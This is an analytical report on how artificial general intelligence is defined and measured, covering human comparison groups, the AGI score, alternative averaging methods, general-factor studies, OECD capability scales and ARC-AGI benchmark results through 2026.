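Even the 99th percentile doesn't require exceptional creativity. In a field with 100,000 researchers, about 1,000 are at or above that level, and very few of them will change the field. Level 5 requires a machine to outperform every human. Legg's full AGI must match the greatest human achievements but need not surpass them, so it falls between Levels 4 and 5.

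The comparison group is easy to lose track of, and Morris and colleagues seem to do so. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But their definition of Expert requires it to be better than 90% of people who can draw well, which is a much harder test.

### How Google DeepMind changed the comparison in 2026

In March 2026, Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed a different comparison group in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They want to test machines against a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school. The sample would be broad to capture the range of human ability. They require some schooling because many real situations call for knowledge that people develop only by adulthood, usually with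 the help of formal education. People and machines would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.

The new proposal also replaces the single level with a profile. For each of ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, planning and social understanding, the profile gives the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms. The paper argues that a machine below the median on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. One above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. The paper doesn't specify which profile would count as AGI.

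The 2026 standard is easier to meet than the 2023 scheme for some abilities and harder for others. Its list of faculties includes legal and medical knowledge, and a machine needs to know much less law to beat the median high-school graduate than to beat the median lawyer. But the 2023 scheme required a given level on only most tasks, so a system could earn a rating despite a serious weakness in, say, long-term memory. Under the 2026 standard, that weakness alone would show that the machine falls short of people.

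Burnell and colleagues also describe a machine at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which could match almost anyone in the sample. If every correlation between faculties were 0.5, roughly 1 person in 100,000 would have such a profile, so a sample of a few thousand would probably contain nobody like that. Even so, the profile wouldn't establish full AGI, because a sample of that size is very unlikely to include an Einstein. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample can capture everything people are capable of.

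The 2026 proposal does not score creativity separately, although the 2023 paper listed it among what a test of AGI should measure. Psychologists often define a creative product as one that is both new and good. Burnell and colleagues object that judgments of quality are subjective and differ from field to field, especially when the product is very unusual. They add that being new and good may be a feature of intelligent behavior in general. They would instead measure abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking, producing many different ideas, knowing about the world and solving problems.

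This may be sensible for everyday creativity, which is hard to separate from coping with unfamiliar situations. But it means a machine could reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties without ever having an important new idea.

### Definitions that most people would fail

In July 2025, a writer on an online forum about AI risk objected to definitions of AGI that exclude most humans. Many people define AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can do on a computer. The writer pointed out that "a human" includes Einstein, so this definition demands genius even though it sounds like ordinary human ability. People can then call AGI a human-level milestone while saying it is far away, because today's machines can't do things that almost no humans can do either.

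The author proposed three terms instead. "Baby AGI" would solve new problems well within the human range, even if below average, and the author believed it already existed. "Weak AGI" would reason as well as an average person but might lack other abilities, such as long-term memory, perception or learning on the job. "Strong AGI" would do everything an average person can do on a computer. A machine that equaled the best humans would count as weak superintelligence.

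Of these, weak AGI is the closest to partial AGI, but it would be less useful than it sounds. An office assistant who reasons well but forgets every conversation overnight can't do the job without help. Everyday life requires memory and learning as well as reasoning, so a target that leaves them out doesn't fully cover everyday reasoning.

One critic replied that everything interesting about humanity is the work of people whom most humans can't match. The critic added that baby AGI had little to do with the dangers writers had discussed for years under the name AGI, and that readers of those warnings would misunderstand the new usage. The author answered that the most famous warnings, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, were about machines far beyond human ability.

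The critic reasonably objects that a familiar word with a new meaning can mislead people, but the claim about humanity is exaggerated. Hospitals, farms and power stations depend on millions of people who will never make a discovery, and a machine that could do only their work would still change society a great deal. However, people who worry mainly about machines that invent new weapons have good reason to want a separate term for machines that can invent.

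Others in the discussion preferred Steven Byrnes's view that AGI is about not knowing how to do something and then figuring it out. The author agreed but complained that Byrnes expected this at the level of a human genius. Byrnes's 2024 FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*, does set a very high standard. It describes an AI that can found a company as skillfully as the world's best chief executive working remotely, and it predicts that future machines will invent science and technology from scratch.

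Inventing science from scratch took many people many centuries, so Byrnes's comparison seems to be with humanity as a whole. This makes some sense, because in his FAQ he imagines millions of copies of the AI running at ten cents an hour each, and a group of several million people would include some remarkable ones. But as a test for a single copy, inventing science requires much more than the ability to figure things out.

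Another participant objected to the average person for a different reason, because most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play about as well as a casual player. This participant suggested comparing the machine with the median person after a month of training. Morris and colleagues deal with the same problem by choosing people who already have the skill, including professionals with decades of experience, whereas people with a month of training are still beginners. A month is enough to become a passable chess player but not a surgeon, so the length of the training would determine how much professional work the target includes.

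### Did Legg lower the bar?

Marcus had made nearly the opposite complaint in 2023, when he accused Legg of moving the goalposts by asking only for better than typical human performance. He compared this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. About 18 months earlier, Marcus had defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. He had asked Legg about it and recalls no controversy at the time.

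The record gives his accusation only limited support. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg was already describing AGI in 2008 as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Legg co-wrote their paper, so it isn't independent evidence. But Gubrud's 1997 definition also centered on ordinary jobs, which suggests that setting the bar near the typical person was not new.

Marcus's better argument is about reliability. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but we expect a calculator to be right every time, not just more often than the average person. Marcus wants an AGI to do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and know the difference. A machine could meet this standard without genius if it were dependable at ordinary tasks, but brilliance wouldn't make up for being erratic.

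Legg said in 2023 that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass, and he took this as a sign of how much progress AI had made. But if "typical performance" means the median on every task, most humans wouldn't pass his own test either. Two years later, Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. That person is more capable than Legg's typical one, but far from a genius.

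### Has AI already matched an individual human?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived. The four are professors of philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they reason that no individual human knows everything or can do every mental task, so we shouldn't demand that of a machine. They argue that if individual people have general intelligence despite their gaps and errors, then current language models have it too.

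The professors judge machines by three tiers of evidence. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, solving problems at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The professors call this tier "superhuman", although humans made all the discoveries that inspired it. They concluded that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that nobody should demand the third because so few humans reach it. Their definition of general intelligence therefore does not require exceptional creativity.

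Legg had told Fry only two months earlier that minimal AGI had not yet arrived. He and the professors both compare machines with ordinary people, but they disagree about how to treat a machine's gaps. For Legg, a single failure at something people can typically do disqualifies a machine, and in late 2025 he saw several such failures. For example, models were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as anyone has to do in a new job. The professors can reply that people have gaps too. Someone with severe amnesia can't learn a new job either, but may still hold a conversation and reason well, and few of us would deny that such a person has general intelligence. But an employer would side with Legg, because the job requires someone who can learn it.

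Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse the professors of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations, and that good scores on standard tests don't prove such competence. They cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition supports their emphasis on flexibility, but it includes no human standard, so it doesn't specify which people an AGI has to match.

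In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. A tester who counted only correct verdicts would have missed this difference. Because confidence can also be tested, the result is a better argument for broader tests than against comparing people and machines by what they do.

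Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the comparison between machines and people. Vannacci argues that we explain people's behavior by calling them intelligent because we don't fully understand how their minds work. Language models need no such explanation, in Vannacci's view, because we know that engineers built them to predict text, and that is enough to account for what they do. To establish AGI, someone would have to find behavior that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, so it is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, however well it performed. The same reasoning would also suggest that people aren't intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

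The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the professors' conclusion depends on functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do rather than by what they are made of. A reader who rejects functionalism could accept every test result the professors cite and still deny that the machines think. This matters less to an employer or a forecaster, because this report defines partial AGI by performance.

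A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the professors switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two meant the same thing. The difference affects which people a machine must match. In everyday speech, almost everyone has general intelligence, including people who are below average at most things, but few people who set out to build an AGI would have been satisfied with a machine that was below average at most things.

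## How separate abilities become one percentage

Testing a machine against people produces a list of results, one for each ability. To turn the list into a figure like 75%, someone has to decide what the percentage measures. Different measures can give the same machine very different percentages.

### One machine, five percentages

Suppose testers score a machine from 0 to 100 in ten domains of mental ability, where 100 is the level of a well-educated adult. If the machine gets 100 in seven domains, 40 in understanding images, and 5 each in storing new memories and judging sounds, its average is 75.

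Calculating four other percentages for the same machine requires a few more assumptions. An office has 120 kinds of job, one for each possible combination of three domains. The machine can do a job only if it has full marks in all three domains, and it gets the jobs it can do right 97 times out of 100. People's average scores on the same tests follow a bell curve centered on 80, with about two thirds of people between 70 and 90. Last year's version of the machine averaged 50.

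| What the percentage measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 750 points out of 1,000 | 75% |
| Share of tasks | 35 of the 120 kinds of job need only the seven strong domains | 29% |
| Share of people outperformed | A score of 75 when people average 80 | 31% |
| Success rate | 97 correct results in 100 attempts at jobs it can do | 97% |
| Share of the remaining distance | 25 of the 50 points that last year's version lacked | 50% |

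All five figures are correct. The machine's maker could advertise 97%, and a competitor could reply with 29%. The share of tasks is low because each job needs several abilities at once, so three weak domains out of ten put 71% of the jobs out of reach. The last figure depends on the starting point. If we measure from zero instead of last year's version, the machine has covered 75% of the distance.

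### How the AGI score works

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks's team, averages scores for separate abilities into one percentage. Its standard is a well-educated adult, who knows what educated people commonly know, so an AGI in this sense doesn't need a lawyer's knowledge of law and a chemist's knowledge of chemistry. The team also leaves out physical skills and economic value. They point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

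The team adapted its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at imagining how a sheet of paper will look when folded, so psychologists infer that both tasks use a broader visual ability. The theory groups many narrow abilities under a smaller number of broad ones, with general intelligence at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

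Factor analysis can only detect abilities in which people differ. If every healthy adult passes a test, the scores don't vary, so the analysis can't detect the ability being tested. One such ability is remembering in the afternoon that you spoke to someone in the morning. Hendrycks's team does test for it, but the theory behind their list can't guarantee that the list covers everything a machine might lack, because the psychologists who developed the theory never had to describe a mind that knew calculus but forgot every conversation.

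The score gives each of ten broad domains 10 points and divides those points among narrower abilities. The paper describes tasks with examples instead of a fixed exam. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and judge the answers, so two testers may give the same system different scores. But testers can use the best tests available at the time, and a company can't raise its score simply by training a model on one known set of questions.

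| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a fixed meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
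| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the color of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only these two models. GPT-5 was a year old by then, so its 57% is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

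Other ways of counting the same results give GPT-5 different percentages. It got full marks in two of the ten domains, or 20%, and in 21 of the 47 narrower abilities, or 45%. It also gained 30 of the 73 points that GPT-4 lacked, or 41%.

The equal weights also affect the total. The team chose them to reward breadth and acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. Oddly, adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Coping with unfamiliar situations is central to everyday reasoning, so a tester interested in partial AGI would probably give far more weight to adaptation, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

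### Where creativity enters the score

None of the ten domains is called creativity. The closest is "retrieval fluency", worth six points within long-term memory retrieval. It includes listing uses for a pencil, finding several ways to express an idea, and thinking of ways to get a reluctant child to school. These tasks resemble psychologists' divergent thinking tests and measure how quickly and easily ideas come. A few other tasks involve making something, such as writing a paragraph, generating an image or finishing a sketch.

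All of this is everyday creativity, and nothing in the score requires an idea that is new to the world. The mathematics domain tests arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A machine that passes these tests gets all 10 points, and it would get no more for proving a famous conjecture.

A system can score 100%, and so count as an AGI, without exceptional creativity. One that scores 75% lacks a quarter of the points for abilities that well-educated adults commonly have. Anyone who calls a system "75% AGI" because it reasons like an ordinary person but isn't a genius is using a different scale, on which 100% includes genius.

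The paper also has separate names for more capable machines. "Recursive AI" could do all AI research without human help, and "superintelligence" would greatly exceed people in almost everything. The team says some important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI, which would make little sense if AGI included every human achievement.

According to the paper, a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered all the tested areas, which is more than having a college degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or can't sing in tune, so a typical adult would probably score below 100%. Finding out how far below would require giving people the same tests. If the typical adult scored 75%, a machine with the same total would be about average overall, though it might have very different strengths.

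### When one weakness outweighs seven strengths

*A Definition of AGI* warns that a machine could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, an "amnesia" that would severely limit what it could do. The paper compares intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts hold back the rest, but its total is a simple sum, so high scores in some domains can make up for a failure in another. It recommends publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total.

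Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means. For scores x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

M(p) = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n scores. Lower values of p give the weakest scores more influence on the result.

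The table shows how much this matters by comparing the machine that scores 100 in seven domains, 40 in one and 5 in two with a machine that scores 75 in every domain.

| Average | p | Uneven machine | Even machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 20 | 75 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 5 | 75 |

The harmonic mean works like average speed over equal distances. If you drive seven equal stretches of road at 100 kilometers an hour, one at 40 and two at 5, your average speed is about 20, because you spend most of the time on the two slowest stretches. A job that uses every ability in turn, and takes longer wherever the machine is weak, would work the same way. The arithmetic mean suits a job where good work on one part can make up for bad work on another, as in an exam with ten separate questions. Choosing p therefore requires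 a claim about how work uses different abilities, and the right choice may differ from job to job.

Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1 rather than choosing a single value. The even machine still scores 75 on this measure, while the uneven one scores about 49.

The even machine is closer to what people usually mean by everyday reasoning, since an ordinary adult has no large gaps in ability, but it isn't necessarily more useful. Suppose that a score of 75 means being right three times out of four, and that errors in different domains are independent. In the office with 120 kinds of job, the even machine would get any given job right about 42% of the time, so someone would have to check everything it did. The uneven machine can do only 35 of the jobs, but it gets those right 97% of the time. A manager who knows which 35 they are might well prefer it. If the machine has to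 handle whatever comes up without a manager, its weak domains matter far more.

When Fourati applied the measure to real models, GPT-5's score fell from 58 to 24 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. The 58 comes from an earlier version of the AGI score. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16, and its harmonic mean rounded to zero.

These figures depend heavily on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which would make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation replaces that score with about a millionth of full marks. Using a hundredth of full marks instead would raise the geometric mean from 16 to about 39 and the overall score from 24 to about 36. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth of full marks from a hundredth.

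One domain can also dominate the result. Fourati considered a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30 in memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, but its score on the new measure would rise from 24 to about 55. This may fairly reflect how much memory matters, but it also means a company could more than double its model's score by adding one modest feature.

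The method gives stranger results within a single domain. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for speech recognition but zero for rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing speech sounds. Its geometric mean for the domain is close to zero, which Fourati takes as a sign that the original score was inflated. But by the same rule, a person who understands every word of a conversation but can't keep a beat would also score close to zero. Lacking an ability that people can easily live without shouldn't reduce the total that much.

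As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. The comparison is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability measure different things. If they measured the same thing, a model that solved nearly all the puzzles would have to be nearly an AGI.

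A second test used 17 published benchmarks, and here Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67. These benchmarks included no test of storing memories over days or weeks, so no zero lowered the result, and the score doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro is almost three times as general as GPT-5. Fourati recognizes the problem and concludes that a system with a serious weakness in any essential ability has only uneven development, not a "fraction of AGI". On that view, nobody should describe an uneven machine as "75% AGI", whichever average they use.

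### Does one general ability still describe AI?

A single number would lose less information if a machine's abilities rose and fell together, as people's tend to. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern in people to one general factor, which he called g. Such a factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in language models by treating each model as a person taking a set of exams. The data covered 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of the main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among these models, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores.

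Part of that 90% reflects progress over time, because newer models are better at almost everything. After removing the time trend, Krakauer found that the factor explained 77%. Comparing models from the same period also removes most of the trend. The factor explained 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for those released over the following six months. Krakauer attributes this drop to companies starting to specialize in areas such as programming or long chains of reasoning, after they had all followed the same approach of using larger models and more data.

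The apparent fall is based on seven models in each period. It may be a result of scores bunching together as models approach full marks on a benchmark, which weakens any correlation with other tests. For the period after September 2024, Krakauer had only four models, tested on four benchmarks, and the figure was 64%. A second factor seemed to separate lengthy reasoning from broad recall, but four models are too few to test whether it was real. In every group large enough to test, only the general factor was statistically significant.

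One general factor therefore still described most of the differences between language models in these data, though perhaps less well than before. Krakauer also argues that, apart from this factor, a model gains in one ability at the expense of another. After the general factor was removed, the correlations between benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24.

But the calculation produces negative correlations almost automatically. The five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the general factor, so once it is removed, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a higher remainder on one benchmark must be offset by lower ones elsewhere. For five tests, this gives an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs. The more specific pattern, in which competition mathematics goes with graduate-level science and school arithmetic goes with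 programming, may still be informative.

Even a very strong general factor wouldn't justify adding abilities into one score. Correlations show whether a model that beats other models on one test also beats them on another, not whether it is equally good at both. If every model lost 40 points on the same test, the correlations would stay the same. A test that every model fails has no variation, so it can't enter the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, a shared weakness this method would have missed. Krakauer's main benchmarks also include no test of creativity, so the study can't show whether creativity rises with the other abilities.

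### A separate scale for creativity

In 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, introduced AI Capability Indicators that rate AI on nine scales without combining them into a total. The scales are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to full human ability.

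The computer scientists Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi wrote the creativity scale, drawing partly on Margaret Boden's work.

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make useful imitations | Sensibly replace an ingredient in a recipe |
| 2 | Make things that are useful and new | Paint a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters |
| 3 | Make things that are also surprising | Win a video game with an unexpected strategy |
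| 4 | Match the creativity of the general population | Write a funny, personal wedding speech |
| 5 | Match world-class creators | Design a fashion style that comes to dominate the market |

The step from level 4 to level 5 is close to the line between everyday and exceptional creativity, so a partial AGI could be a system at level 4 on this scale. The AGI score cannot represent that target. Professional creativity is harder to place on the scale. A good advertising designer, for example, is more creative than the general population but not world-class, and so falls somewhere between the top two levels.

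The scale's first three levels describe what a system makes, while the upper two also describe how it works. At level 5, the system must decide for itself what to create and pursue its own goals. A machine that produced a revolutionary theory at a physicist's request would not reach level 5, although the theory would be just as useful. Anyone who defines partial AGI by performance would have to assess the quality of a system's work separately from how independently it works.

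The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. A system could score 100% in *A Definition of AGI* and still miss the OECD benchmark, which is much harder because it includes world-class creativity and a capable robot body.

Adding up levels from separate ability scales doesn't give a meaningful percentage, because the levels only show order, like first, second and third place in a race. If partial AGI is defined as level 5 on eight scales and level 4 on creativity, its levels add up to 44 out of 45, or 98%. But this total counts every step between levels as equal, and there is no reason to assume that the step from an ordinary wedding speech to world-class art is the same size as the step from imitating a recipe to painting an original portrait.

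Other scales would also bring exceptional work back into the definition. The knowledge scale gives scientific research as an example of level 5, and the top level of the problem-solving scale covers complex problems across science, law and medicine. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Anyone using them to define a partial target would have to choose a level on each scale separately.

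In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, experts put language, creativity, knowledge and vision at level 3 and the other five scales at level 2. The example for creativity was AlphaZero, a program whose strategies in games such as chess had surprised people, while language models were typically at level 2 on that scale. These ratings describe AI in November 2024 and are no guide to what it can do now. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* leaves reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 for the next edition, and the OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

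The ratings fall in a narrow range partly because of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what was still hard for it on the upper ones, so almost any ability was likely to be rated near the middle. They also had to rely on their own judgment where good tests didn't exist, as with creativity. The AGI score uses more precise tasks for most of what it measures, but it doesn't cover every ability.

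The OECD has since begun using a single number, the "capability gap" between the nine ratings and the abilities that each occupation requires (OECD, 2026). The gap is smallest for routine office and administrative work and largest for jobs that depend on judgment, understanding people and taking responsibility. Because the occupation determines which abilities matter, the same AI system can be close to meeting the requirements of one job and far from meeting those of another.

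## How everyday reasoning is tested

Any percentage depends on the tests used to produce it, and everyday reasoning is hard to test. Most exams test things that only some people know, but nearly everyone is capable of everyday reasoning, such as working out where a stranger keeps the cups. A machine that has read much of the internet may also answer an ordinary question from memory instead of reasoning. Some researchers have tried to avoid both problems by building tests from tasks that people find easy and machines get wrong.

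### Learning a game without instructions

The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI, a series the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. He defines intelligence as how efficiently someone learns new skills. By this standard, a person who plays decent chess after 50 games may be more intelligent than one who needed 10,000 games to play well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

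In the first version, the test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its tasks combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the test taker must work out. For instance, a colored dot might show which way a shape should move. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

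ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button, and a way to select a cell. The player has to work out what the keys do and how to win. For example, a player might press a key, see a square move, discover that it can't pass through walls, and guess that it has to reach a shape on the far side. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

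The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the machine took, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine needs 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and the test stops a machine that has used five times the human number of actions.

### Whose performance counts as 100%

ARC Prize tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, and the average person scored 66%, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. ARC Prize still describes the tasks as fully solvable by people, because at least two people solved each one. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that some tasks could have met this requirement by luck. If nine people try a task that only one person in nine can solve, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of them will solve it, so a test designer who starts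 with many such tasks will keep some of them. The post puts the typical human score at around 50%.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and usually had about ten people try each game. They got one attempt and no instructions, and earned a $5 bonus for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. It was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave too much weight to luck, because one unlucky early choice could put the baseline out of reach.

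ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the results at launch as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." But in ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, which were the easier ones, individual players finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). A machine that scores 100% is therefore as efficient as the typical person who succeeds, which is a higher standard than matching the typical person.

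In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. The criticism is fair for the human score of 100%. momom2 also objected that machines lose points for being less efficient than people, but this can't explain most of the gap. The test stops machines at five times the human number of actions, so every level a machine finishes scores at least (1/5)², or 4%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.50%, so it would have scored at most 12.5% even with full marks for every level it finished.

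### From under 1% to a full score

The models improved quickly. This table shows some of the main results on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, with and without an adapted test setup.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

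ARC Prize published the 100% figure, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the foundation's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup. Models had already scored highly on the earlier versions. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, used that score as evidence against AGI arriving very soon and recommended following the ARC-AGI results as the best measure of progress. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

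The adapted setup differs from the standard one mainly in what the model retains between actions. In the standard setup, the model's private reasoning disappears after each action, and only the notes it writes carry over. The adapted setup keeps the private reasoning and summarizes the older parts of a long game.

OpenAI had asked for these changes before GPT-6 came out. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that GPT-5.6 had struggled to learn partly because the official setup threw away its reasoning and cut off the beginning of long games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to compare companies fairly. From September, ARC Prize published both kinds of score.

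Memory affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when effort was set to "none", but at most 62.7% without it at any level.

Special setups warrant suspicion. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in that setup came from the researchers. OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for these games, and the company uses the same kind of memory in its products.

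The human players could also remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, so in this respect the adapted setup is the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to win with the standard setup. An employer would care more about how the product works in practice, including its memory.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the run that scored 99.9% at the "high" setting cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

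### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, and repeated this when GPT-6 Astra came close to one. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. Everyday problems are often less clearly defined. Someone trying to calm a quarrel between two colleagues may not know what a good outcome would be, and words that worked one day may not work the next.

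ARC Prize has written that we do not have AGI as long as the gap between people and machines on such games remains. Closing the gap would remove one argument against AGI but would not establish AGI, because a machine could still fail at something the games leave out, such as understanding a vague request. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgment, based on his own and other users' experience, but it is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 score.

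Another reason for caution is that models can practice for a test. A company can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Chollet wanted to measure how well a model learns new skills, but a model trained this way no longer has to learn one during the test. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not the companies intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the codes that ARC tasks use, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its color codes.

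A model may also solve a task without learning a reusable rule. *PotARCin* (2026) examines this for the first version by testing whether the rule carries over to closely related tasks.

To make ARC-AGI-3 harder to practice for, the foundation kept 110 of its 135 games private and made them different from the public ones. It also ignores scores on the public games. A company could still train on thousands of invented games in the same style, and outsiders could not be sure whether it had. The full scores are strong evidence that models can learn unfamiliar games of this kind efficiently, but weaker evidence about learning in general.

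ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. These tests may be useful for studying more powerful AI, but most people would fail them, so a partial AGI doesn't need to pass them.

### Simple questions, asked again and again

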